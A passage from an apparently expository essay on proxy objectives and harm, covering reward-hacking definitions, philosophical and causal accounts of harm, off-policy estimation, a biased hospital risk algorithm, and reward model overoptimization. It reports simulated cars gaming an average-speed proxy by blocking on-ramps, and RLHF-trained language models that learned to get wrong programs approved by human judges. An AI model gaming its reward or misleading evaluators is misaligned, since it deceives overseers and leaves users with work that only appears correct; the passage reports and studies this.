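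They tested the definition in several simulations. In one, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed, which is normally high when commutes are short. The cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic already on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true rewards below are in thousands. Each is the median of five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

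| Policy in the traffic simulation | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy, which imitates human driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with a penalty for straying from the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

The policy that blocked the ramps scores far below the base policy and clearly counts as reward hacking. The policy with the penalty doesn't count, because it beats the base policy by 1.13. But it falls 0.22 short of the policy trained on the true objective, so it also has a shortfall under the gap formula. Laidlaw and colleagues accept this consequence and say they wouldn't necessarily call a mediocre result reward hacking.

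Marklund and colleagues object that the reference policy is a free choice. It may be a very good policy, so a system could do worse than it without doing damage. They add that a single baseline gives no scale, so it can't separate a small loss from a disaster. Their own definition uses the value of the world without the system and the value of a world with no relation to what people want, and measures how far the system moves the outcome from the first towards the second. A robot that breaks a vase moves it slightly in that direction, while the feed doesn't, because its outcome is 4 better than no service.

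Richens and colleagues see the freedom to choose a baseline as an advantage. They argue that the question "was this harmful?" has no general answer, and that people usually assume a comparison without stating it, such as a placebo when they discuss a drug or standard care when they discuss a negligent doctor. This seems right for ordinary judgements of harm, though a fixed baseline is more useful for a theory of catastrophe. But free choice also lets a company pick the comparison that makes it look best, so a claim about harm is hard to assess without a stated baseline.

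### What three causal tests remove

The causal tests in incident reporting have baselines too, and the numbers for the feed show how far apart they are.

The AI Incident Database's test compares an outcome with what would have happened without the system or its contribution. If editors remove the whole feed, the baseline is no service, and the users as a group have gained 4. Editors could still record that someone slept through a job interview, but not that a different ranking would have given everyone else better evenings. Atherton and McGregor's wording also allows editors to remove a single output, such as one video, but the feed would then show the next video in the ranking, and little would change.

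The European Commission's draft test removes only the incident or malfunction. The feed has neither, so the test compares 4 with 4, and the loss is zero no matter how much a better feed would have been worth.

The third test comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University whose annotators classify incidents in the AI Incident Database. According to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, they record a clear link between a technology and a harm only if they find that the technology was involved, that its behaviour can be directly linked to the harm, and that the harm might not have happened if the technology had "acted differently". This test compares the service with the same service behaving differently, so the baseline could be the previous version, the best feasible feed or the full optimum. Of the three tests, only CSET's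 can therefore cover an objective failure in a service that is useful overall, if the failure consists of getting 4 instead of 5, 6 or 7.

The CSET test is broad because it doesn't specify how differently the technology should have acted, and for almost any harm, some other behaviour might have avoided it. The test relies mainly on the requirement of a direct link to exclude weak cases. The annotators also start from a reported adverse outcome, so the test can help explain a known harm but can't reveal an unnoticed one.

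### Whose objective counts

Everything so far has taken *V* as given, but someone has to decide whose purposes it represents, and research papers differ on this. Laidlaw and colleagues take the true reward from the system designer's intent, whereas Skalse and colleagues write about aligning systems with their users' intentions. For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the system could serve the user, the designer or the company. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) calls an AI misaligned whenever the reward function behind its behaviour differs from the "true welfare of relevant humans", and those humans could include people who never use it.

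The choice of whose values to use can change the sign of the result as easily as the choice of baseline can. The illustration with four attributes gives different results for the same system, starting state and final state. The designer, who valued all four attributes equally, ended up 1.9 below the start. A company that cared only about advertising revenue would have seen it rise from 1 to 7.1, a gain of 6.1. Users who cared about everything except revenue would have gone from 15 to 7.1, a loss of 7.9.

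The provider's intention is often on record, but using it lets the company set its own standard, as the EU draft's "as intended" does. By that standard, a feed openly built to maximise minutes couldn't have an objective failure. The numbers in this section use the users' judgement instead, because the complaint is that their evenings went badly. However, users don't all want the same thing, and an average lets large gains for some outweigh losses for others.

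The users' judgement also leaves out effects on everyone else. Suppose many people enjoy a video that falsely accuses a local shop of fraud. They may rate their time as well spent, while the shopkeeper, who has never opened the app, loses customers. Counting that loss requires a public objective, and somebody then has to decide how much the shopkeeper's income matters compared with the viewers' enjoyment. A company can survey its users about their time on the app, but it has no equally simple way to ask the public how to weigh the two.

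### Is a perfect optimum a fair standard?

A company might reasonably object to being compared with the full optimum, a feed worth 7, because that comparison assumes its engineers could have optimised the intended objective directly. Every real service would fail such a test. Laidlaw and colleagues could train a policy on the true objective only because they had built that objective into their simulations, and they describe such training as impossible in practice.

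Even training on the true objective doesn't guarantee the best result. Laidlaw and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a robot that waters tomatoes. The proxy rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. Training on the true objective earned a true reward of 8.54, while training on the proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy earned 9.17. The gap formula assumes that training finds the best policy for each objective, but here it evidently didn't find the best one for the true objective.

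Richens and colleagues raise a related objection to a rival definition by Beckers and colleagues, one version of which measures harm against the best available action. Some patients who die after the treatment that cures 60% would have survived with the other one. This version counts them as harmed by the treatment they received, although that treatment never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Doctors would normally call it less effective for those patients, not harmful. But Richens and colleagues accept that the best action may be the right comparison for a doctor who can tell in advance which treatment will work. By the same reasoning, the more a company knew about what would have served its users, the fairer it is to judge the company by this standard.

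Using the best feasible alternative, worth 6 for the feed, avoids much of the unfairness because it holds the company only to what it could have built. This alternative can be close to the optimum. In the traffic simulation, a penalty on the original proxy recovered almost all of the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, people can gain from an incomplete proxy if they keep revising it as conditions change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a faulty proxy and correct it using comparisons between pairs of outcomes. In their benchmarks, this matched or beat the other methods they tried and needed far fewer comparisons. However, the preferences came from a simulated judge with access to the true objective, whereas a video company would have to get them from real viewers.

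Feasibility also depends on the date and on how much cost a company should have to bear. A method published in 2024 doesn't show what a company could have done in 2020. A feed worth 6 to its users may bring in less advertising than one worth 4. If "feasible" means feasible without losing any watch time, then the previous version, which people watched less, wasn't feasible either. The current feed might then be the best available, and the loss of 2 would disappear from the table even though people used the feed in exactly the same way.

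## Whether falling short of a better outcome is a harm

Users are better off with the video feed than with no feed, but worse off than they would be with a better one. Whether this shortfall is a harm or only a smaller benefit depends on what harm is. Philosophers disagree about that, and many of their arguments use an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but decides to keep them.

### The counterfactual comparative account

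Richens and colleagues describe the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. In Carlson's (2018) formulation, an event or action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been on balance better off without it, and benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off without it. The account explains why even a painless death can harm someone, since she loses the happy years she would otherwise have had.

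Something can harm a person in one respect without harming them overall. A vaccination hurts a child but benefits the child overall if it prevents a serious disease. Likewise, someone could lose sleep to the feed and still be better off with it on balance. Incident definitions tend to list particular harms, such as injury to health, so the lost sleep might count even if the feed did not harm that person overall.

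The account compares an act with what would have happened without it, which may not be the best thing that could have happened. Different acts by the same company therefore have different baselines. If the company had not released the latest version of the feed, it would presumably have kept the previous one, which was worth 5 to users, while the latest is worth 4, so the release harmed them on average. If the company had never offered a feed, users would have had none, so offering one benefited them. Neither comparison involves the better feed that the company never built.

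### Golf clubs, a cannonball and tear gas

Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to get them, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not kept the clubs, so the counterfactual account implies that Batman harmed him. Hanna, in *Harm* (2016), quotes this case from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who finds the result implausible because Batman merely failed to benefit Robin.

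Hanna and another defender of the account, Neil Feit, think the objection is weaker than it looks. They argue that harm requires an event, and that not giving a present may not be one. Batman did decide to keep the clubs, but without that decision he might have dithered or forgotten about them, and Robin would still have had none. If Robin would have received the clubs without that decision, they are willing to say that the decision harmed him. A company could not easily use the first part of this defence, because choosing what a feed optimises is usually an event, such as a decision made at a meeting on a particular date.

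A variant of the case is closer to the feed. Batman has two sets of clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse one, which is still very good. Otherwise, he would have given Robin the better set. The counterfactual account therefore implies that this generous act harms Robin. One proposed repair counts only losses that someone brings about, not losses they merely allow. It doesn't help here, because Batman brings about Robin's situation by giving him a present.

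The account also misses some obvious harms. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses another of Bradley's cases, in which Batman drops dead of a heart attack and a flaming cannonball hits his body a millisecond later. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so he would have been no better off without the heart attack, and the counterfactual account implies that it did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause produces the effect before another can. In the paper's military version, a drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels were about to kill everyone in it.

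Feit answers that the heart attack and the cannonball together harmed Batman, since he would have lived if neither had happened. On his view, the heart attack by itself is still harmless, which is hard to accept. But joint harm fits competing apps quite well. If a rival's feed would have taken up the same evenings, the company can argue that its own feed made no difference, and the rival can argue the same. Users could still be worse off than they would have been without either feed.

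In the third case, the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he had not sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. The Joker surely harmed Batman, which is the result we get if we compare his act with leaving Batman alone. If we compare it with what he would otherwise have done, he benefited Batman. But if an act were harmful whenever any available alternative would have been better for the person, anyone who didn't give away everything they own would harm all the people who could have received it.

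Alastair Norcross argues that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the context makes salient, and *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him. Klocksiem, in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, also makes the comparison depend on context, but does so to save the standard account. The forthcoming *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the standard account's problems to its use of the same criterion for every act, and proposes giving priority to the alternatives relevant to the situation.

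Bradley concludes that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that moral theory should do without it. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, agree that the existing accounts face counterexamples that seem to refute them, but they keep the concept and analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being. Regulators can't drop the concept as Bradley proposes, because their rules already use the word. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the original proposal for the EU's AI Act.

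### When a missing benefit becomes a harm

When a useful service optimises the wrong objective, the case resembles Batman's present of the second-best clubs. Users are better off with the service, but they complain that the company could have given them something better. We don't normally say that a novelist who could have written a better book has harmed readers.

This defence covers only the users who gain. If the feed leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, it has harmed them on the ordinary counterfactual account, even if the average user benefits. For everyone else, a critic needs a reason to think the company owed them more than it gave.

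A promise is one reason to count falling short of a better outcome as a harm. Richens and colleagues change the golf example so that Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid for a set of clubs. If she doesn't hand them over, she harms him, although she physically does the same thing as someone who decides not to give a present. By the same logic, a company that sells subscriptions to a feed of "videos worth your time" may harm its subscribers if it ranks the videos by predicted viewing time instead.

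A duty can also make the better outcome the baseline. If clinical guidelines require a doctor to treat a patient and the doctor does nothing, the natural comparison is with the treatment. A passer-by with no duty of care who does nothing has failed to benefit the patient, because the natural comparison is with doing nothing. An AI system that helps to diagnose patients is more like the doctor than the passer-by, so its users have a better case than a video feed's users do that falling short of a better outcome harmed them.

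An entitlement matters most when the person ends up no worse off than before. If a biased model rejects a job applicant, they still have whatever job they already had, so they may have lost nothing compared with having no recruitment system. But the law entitles them to an assessment without discrimination, and they can complain that they didn't get one.

Reasonable expectations can come from habit alone. Beckers and colleagues suppose that Robin has long been Batman's caddy and that Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. If Batman then keeps the clubs, he quite plausibly harms Robin. They say the same about a customer who leaves no tip in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not about one in a European country where nobody expects a tip. Courts face a related question when they decide whether a product's design is defective.

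People who liked the feed's previous version could argue that the company had led them to expect it to stay that good. Their case is weaker than the caddy's if the service is free and its terms allow changes, but they still have one. People whose feed has optimised minutes of use since launch can't make that argument, because they have never seen a better version. Expectation is therefore an awkward basis for judging systems that optimise the wrong objective, because a company that has always served people badly has given them little reason to expect more.

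### Bad states without a comparison

A non-comparative account of harm doesn't depend on what users would otherwise have had. Gardner (2014) describes it as the view that an event harms someone if it causes her to be in a state that is bad regardless of how it compares with any other she would or could have been in. Elizabeth Harman's version, which Richens and colleagues quote, covers pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death.

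If the feed keeps someone awake until they become ill, their illness is bad no matter how their year would have gone without the feed. But investigators still have to show that the feed caused it, and Richens and colleagues point out that formal methods for identifying causes rely on counterfactuals. On this account, judging that a state is bad requires no counterfactual comparison, but judging what caused it still does.

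The non-comparative account also excludes some clear harms. If someone wins the lottery and a thief takes half the money, the victim is still rich, so they are not in a bad state, but the thief has harmed them. A pleasant enough evening on the feed that could have been much better is a similar case. Gardner also concludes that the account is inadequate. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* combines it with a comparison over time, so that harm can be either losing well-being or being in a state of ill-being. A user whose life was equally mediocre before and after the feed would have suffered no loss by this comparison, even if their life would have improved without the feed.

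Matthew Hanser's *The Metaphysics of Harm* (2008) treats harm as an event that a person undergoes. In the passages Richens and colleagues quote, someone suffers harm by losing some quantity of a basic good, or by being prevented from gaining it. Someone who would have learned the guitar without the feed might count as harmed, if the skill is a basic good. But Richens and colleagues object that the definition doesn't attribute harm to a particular cause. A patient killed by a doctor and a patient killed by a disease have suffered the same loss, but a reporting system needs to distinguish them.

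### Harm relative to a default action

Richens and colleagues turn the counterfactual account into a formula with three ingredients. The first is a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes and from background factors that differ between people. The other two are a utility function *U*, which represents how good each outcome is for the person, and a default action *ā*, with which they compare the action that somebody took. Leaving out the circumstances that the action can't affect, the harm done by action *a* when the outcome is *y* is:

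*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*y*′</sub> P(*Y*<sub>*ā*</sub> = *y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*ā*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *y*))

Here *y*′ ranges over the outcomes that the default action might have produced, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The maximum sets to zero any case in which the person would have done no better under the default, so a possible gain can't cancel a possible loss.

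In the example from the previous section, two medical treatments each save 80% of patients. The model uses three independent factors to determine whether each patient survives. Half of patients are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. Surviving has a utility of 1 and dying 0.

Suppose the default is no treatment, and a patient dies after treatment 2. The patient must have been allergic to it. There is a 50% chance that they were also robust and would have lived untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Since 20% of patients die this way, the expected harm of giving treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The only patients who die after treatment 1 are those who are resistant to it and not robust. They would also have died untreated, so the expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

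The formula for benefit mirrors the one for harm. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. The last row below applies their model with a different default.

| Action | Default | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | No treatment | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Treatment 2 | No treatment | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
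| Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |

Treatment 1 harms nobody if the default is no treatment. With the same patients and drugs, its expected harm is 0.16 if the default is treatment 2, because some of the patients who die on treatment 1 would have survived on treatment 2.

The table also shows that harm in this sense differs from the gap between a proxy and the intended objective. If the intended objective is survival, a system that always chooses treatment 2 does as well as one that always chooses treatment 1, but treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues prove a more general result about objectives that, like standard machine learning objectives, score only what actually happened. If people care to some degree about outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default, then for any such objective, the way actions lead to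 outcomes can change so that an agent can maximise the objective and still do needless harm. Harm is needless if another action would have had less expected harm and at least as much expected utility.

Avoiding the extra harm can require giving up little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from clinical trials, a dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that the harm an AI system expects from its decisions can't be inferred from its behaviour alone, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether a system takes such trade-offs into account.

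### Harm relative to a default utility

Beckers and colleagues also use a causal model and a utility function, but their default is a level of utility, *d*, instead of an action. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- The person's actual utility is below *d*.
- The event, rather than some alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

Their test for causation is more permissive than the but-for test because it lets an investigator hold some facts as they actually were while changing the event. Batman was already dead from the heart attack when the cannonball hit, so the cannonball did not kill him. If the investigator removes the heart attack but holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

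One of their examples is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take control, so the software steers into a safety fence and Bob is hurt. His utility is 0.5. It would have been 0 if he had hit the stationary car, and 1 if he had escaped injury. The default utility is also 1.

1. Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default of 1, which meets the first condition.
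2. Bob's car did not hit the stationary car. If one holds that fact fixed and removes the swerve, Bob is unhurt and his utility is 1. The swerve therefore caused the worse outcome, which meets the second condition, and it harmed him.
3. A further condition separates harm from what they call strict harm. Without the swerve, Bob would really have hit the stationary car and had a utility of 0. The swerve was therefore not strictly harmful, and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.
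4. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle in time. If he is right and the model includes that option, the swerve strictly harmed him.

In the golf clubs example, Robin has no claim to a present, so the default is that he has no clubs. His utility is not below that default, so Batman did not harm him by not giving him any. If Robin is the caddy who always gets clubs, the default is higher and Batman did harm him.

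If the default is no service, the feed does not harm users who gain from it, but the latest release could be harmful if the default is the previous version. A default of a perfect feed would not alone establish harm, because the second condition still requires an alternative that would have led to a better outcome. Beckers and colleagues include that condition partly because surgery can bring only temporary relief from some diseases. The patient's default may be full health, but it seems wrong to say that a successful operation harmed them.

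### Who chooses the default

Each group describes cases that it thinks the other's definition gets wrong. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, as the doctor did, then Richens and colleagues' formula compares the prescription with itself and yields no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline and need not be the right thing to do, and that the default in this case should be no treatment.

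Their counterexample concerns failing to benefit. Alice keeps her golf club, and Eve robs Bob, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he'd had a club. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice has also harmed Bob by not giving him her club. If harm is measured against a default action instead, Alice's default can be keeping her club, so she hasn't harmed Bob. This seems to be an advantage when several people or companies contribute to an outcome but don't all owe the victim the same thing.

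Both accounts require someone to decide what the person should be compared with before calculating harm, and that choice can determine the answer. One could object that the moral judgement is therefore made in choosing the default, and that the mathematics only works out what follows from it. Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to the rival definition, saying that it can be hard to choose a default utility except by "selecting whatever default utility gives the desired solution". Their own default actions are open to much the same objection, and neither group offers a general method for choosing a default.

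Richens and colleagues call the dependence on context "a feature rather than a fault" and compare it to measuring the effect of a treatment, which also requires choosing what to compare the treatment with. Beckers and colleagues also call it a feature, because it explains why reasonable people disagree. For example, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may be using different defaults.

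This is a good reply to the charge that the definitions are arbitrary, but it does little to help a regulator or a database editor who has to make a decision. Beckers and colleagues describe a system that is better than human doctors at detecting brain tumours overall but misses one that surgeons could have removed, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human diagnosis would probably have achieved. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that the policy could have produced. The family and the hospital might agree on every medical fact and still disagree about harm. The hospital could avoid some of this dispute by telling patients, before it starts using the system, which standard of diagnosis it is promising them.

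## Why the intended-objective outcome is not observed, and when it can be estimated

Suppose the company, its users and a regulator agree to compare the video feed with one that ranks videos by how users would rate them. They still have to find out how the year would have gone with that other feed, and four separate gaps make this hard:

- Each user lived through only one version of the year.
- The company never ran the ratings feed.
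- The company recorded minutes watched, but not whether users judged their time well spent.
- If everyone had used the ratings feed, video makers and other users would have behaved differently too.

Researchers have ways to narrow each gap, but closing one usually leaves the others open.

### One user, one version of the year

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes, which are the results the same person would have under each option. Let *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(m) be the value of the year to user *i* with the minutes feed, and *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(r) its value with the ratings feed. The difference *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(r) − *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(m) is what the company's choice lost or gained that user. We can observe only *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(m) for anyone who had the minutes feed. The table gives both values for four invented users.

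| User | Minutes feed | Ratings feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| Ben | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Chloe | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Dev | 2 | 8 | +6 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | +2 |

In reality, the company could see only one of the two values for each user. But if it had many such users and randomly assigned each one a feed, the average in each group would be close to the average of the corresponding column, so it could estimate the average difference of 2. This works because the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, and each average uses values from only one column. The company could do the same for any group it can identify in advance, such as people who already watch after midnight.

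The averages could not show that Chloe is better off with the minutes feed. Shuffling the ratings column would change which users gain and lose, but both averages would stay the same. Richens and colleagues explain that this matters for but-for questions because the probability that an outcome would not have happened without its cause, given that both happened, depends on results under two incompatible conditions. Nobody can measure those results together, so an investigator needs a causal model as well as data, or has to accept a range of answers. Giving each user both feeds in alternate weeks would help a little, but no two weeks are alike, and habits can carry over from one to the next.

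### Estimating a feed that nobody ran

Trying out a new policy can be costly or risky in fields such as medicine or education. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) gives this as the reason for off-policy estimation, which uses records from an old policy to estimate how a different one would perform. For example, if an old video feed rarely showed a video that a new feed would show often, the estimate should give more weight to each logged result for that video.

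*Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives a standard formula. Let μ be the old policy and π the new one. In each of *n* logged cases, the old policy chose item *a*<sub>*i*</sub> in situation *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, with result *r*<sub>*i*</sub>. The estimated value of the new policy is:

(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [π(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / μ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)] × *r*<sub>*i*</sub>

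The fraction is the weight given to each result. Calculating it requires knowing how likely the old policy was to make each choice, so *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) assumes a log that records this probability along with the situation, the choice and the result.

Suppose a feed has three videos and shows one at a time, and viewers rate each from one to five stars. The log covers 100 showings.

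| Video | Average rating | Old probability | New probability | Weight | Times in log | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60% | 10% | 1/6 | 60 | 20 |
| B | 3 | 30% | 30% | 1 | 30 | 90 |
| C | 5 | 10% | 60% | 6 | 10 | 300 |

The weighted totals add up to 410, so the estimated average rating for the new feed is 4.1, compared with 2.6 for the old one. The estimate is correct, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.1, and the company got it without showing the new feed to anyone.

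Now suppose the old feed showed A 70% of the time, B 30% of the time and C never. The weights for A and B are 1/7 and 1, the totals are 20 and 90, and the estimate is 1.1, which is lower than any video's rating and would lead the company to reject a feed much better than its own. The estimate is 3.0 too low because it omits the new feed's 60% chance of showing C multiplied by C's rating of 5. It would also have been 1.1 if viewers had hated C, because the log contains no ratings of C.

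The formula therefore needs full support, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of choosing everything the new policy might choose. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) points out that when this condition fails, the weights no longer average 1. In the second example they average 0.4, so an analyst who knows both policies can at least notice the problem. The same paper considers a platform that explores only within a fixed percentage of its current ranking weights. The platform's log covers no feed outside that range, though it may look varied.

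Estimation is harder still for feeds that always put the highest-scoring video first. Three videos can appear in six orders, and *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) shows that if the old policy always uses the same order, the condition fails for the other five. The paper proposes weights based on clicks to reduce the resulting bias.

An estimate may be unreliable even if the old feed had a small chance of showing a video. If the old feed showed C once in 1,000 times and the new one would show it 60% of the time, each result for C gets a weight of 600, and a single bored viewer can change the estimate substantially. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) finds that an estimate can sometimes have a smaller overall error if the old policy never chose such rare items, although it is then biased. Outcomes that build up over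 time are harder to estimate because the ratios for successive choices multiply, and a year of lost sleep depends on thousands of choices. If the new feed is twice as likely as the old one to make each of just 20 choices in an evening, that evening's result gets a weight of more than a million.

The method therefore works best for small changes to a ranking. The more a feed optimised for users' judgement would differ from one optimised for minutes spent, the less we can learn about it from the old log.

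### Missing outcomes and other people's behaviour

Reweighting can estimate only outcomes that somebody recorded. If the company's log contains minutes watched, the formula estimates how many minutes people would have watched with the ratings feed, which is not what the critics want to know. YouTube narrows this gap by surveying viewers and predicting the missing answers. A company that starts such surveys this year can't recover what viewers would have answered last year.

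The notation *Y*<sub>*i*</sub>(r) also implicitly assumes that a user's year depends only on their own feed, but it may depend on everyone's. If 1% of users get the ratings feed, video makers will keep making videos for the other 99%, and the test users will choose from videos that suit the minutes feed. If the whole platform switched, some makers would change what they produce, others would leave, and friends would share different videos. The small test could understate the benefit of switching, because better videos have yet to appear, or overstate it, because makers have yet to learn how to game the ratings. Live experiments on feeds share this weakness if they change the ranking for only a few people.

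### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

Sometimes another source has recorded something close to the intended outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial system that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The system was meant to help patients with complex health needs, but it used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's costs the next year. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

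The researchers obtained the system's scores, inputs and objective for patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified anyone at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers linked the scores to medical records, which showed how ill the patients actually were.

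The system predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. At the same level of illness, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year, probably in part because they had worse access to care. A system that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underrate Black patients' needs. The fault lay in the objective, so checking how accurately the system predicted costs would have missed it.

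Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a different selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

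| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The simulated swap gives a higher figure than the retrained model (46.5% versus 26.7%), partly because the swap used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, while the model had to predict them from the previous year's claims. The model is therefore the better guide to what a developer could have built.

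However, the scores alone did not decide who enrolled in the programme. Doctors also had a say, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. That share would have been 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of the original score.

These simulations show who would have been chosen, but not how anyone's health would have changed. Working out who benefits most from extra care is a causal problem, which health systems avoid by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. If that assumption is wrong, choosing sicker patients might do less good than one would expect from the numbers. The simulated swap also takes places from healthier White patients, and nobody estimated what those patients would lose.

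The measure of illness, a count of conditions, is also a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues write that health has no single, precise measure. The count gives mild and severe conditions equal weight, and it may miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor. If poor access to care leads to fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs, the count probably understates Black patients' needs too. But laboratory results and vital signs support the main finding, because Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

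The manufacturer confirmed the study's result in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The study led to a feasible alternative target, combining health and cost, that cut this excess to 7,758.

### Laboratory measurement of proxy over-optimisation

In the hospital, researchers compared a few finished models. Measuring how the intended objective changes as a system optimises its proxy harder would require scoring a huge number of outputs on that objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found a way to do this for language models. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, and then optimise the language model for the predicted score. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the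 side effects was too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels, and optimised for the proxies' scores.

One method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks one. As *n* grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. The gold score fitted this formula:

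*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at 1 when *d* = 2, return to its starting level when *d* = 4, and then keep falling. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores.

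Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn to score longer answers higher, and keep doing so at lengths where extra text no longer helps. Ordinary noise doesn't explain the fall, because if the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

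The experiment recovers the missing comparison only because the researchers chose which labels to treat as the truth. They acknowledge that it captures errors in predicting those labels but not differences between the labels and what people want. Such differences are the main complaint about the video feed.

Later studies have used different stand-ins. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and then fall when they trained models directly on preferences without a separate reward model. They had GPT-4 judge the models' summaries against those in a dataset. The largest model showed little or no decline with one of the three training methods.

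In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used tasks with known answers and human judges. In the programming task, the intended objective was to pass all of a problem's tests (34 on average), and the proxy was to pass the two simplest. After the model was trained on the proxy, people approved 14.3 percentage points more of its programs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. User satisfaction surveys can therefore miss this kind of failure or make it look like progress.

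Wen and colleagues also trained models on the intended objective, a comparison that is normally missing. These models became more correct, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. But in a reading task, where training rewarded only choosing the right answer, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing and left many judges unsure. Users needed explanations they could check as well as correct answers, so what had seemed to be the intended objective was incomplete.

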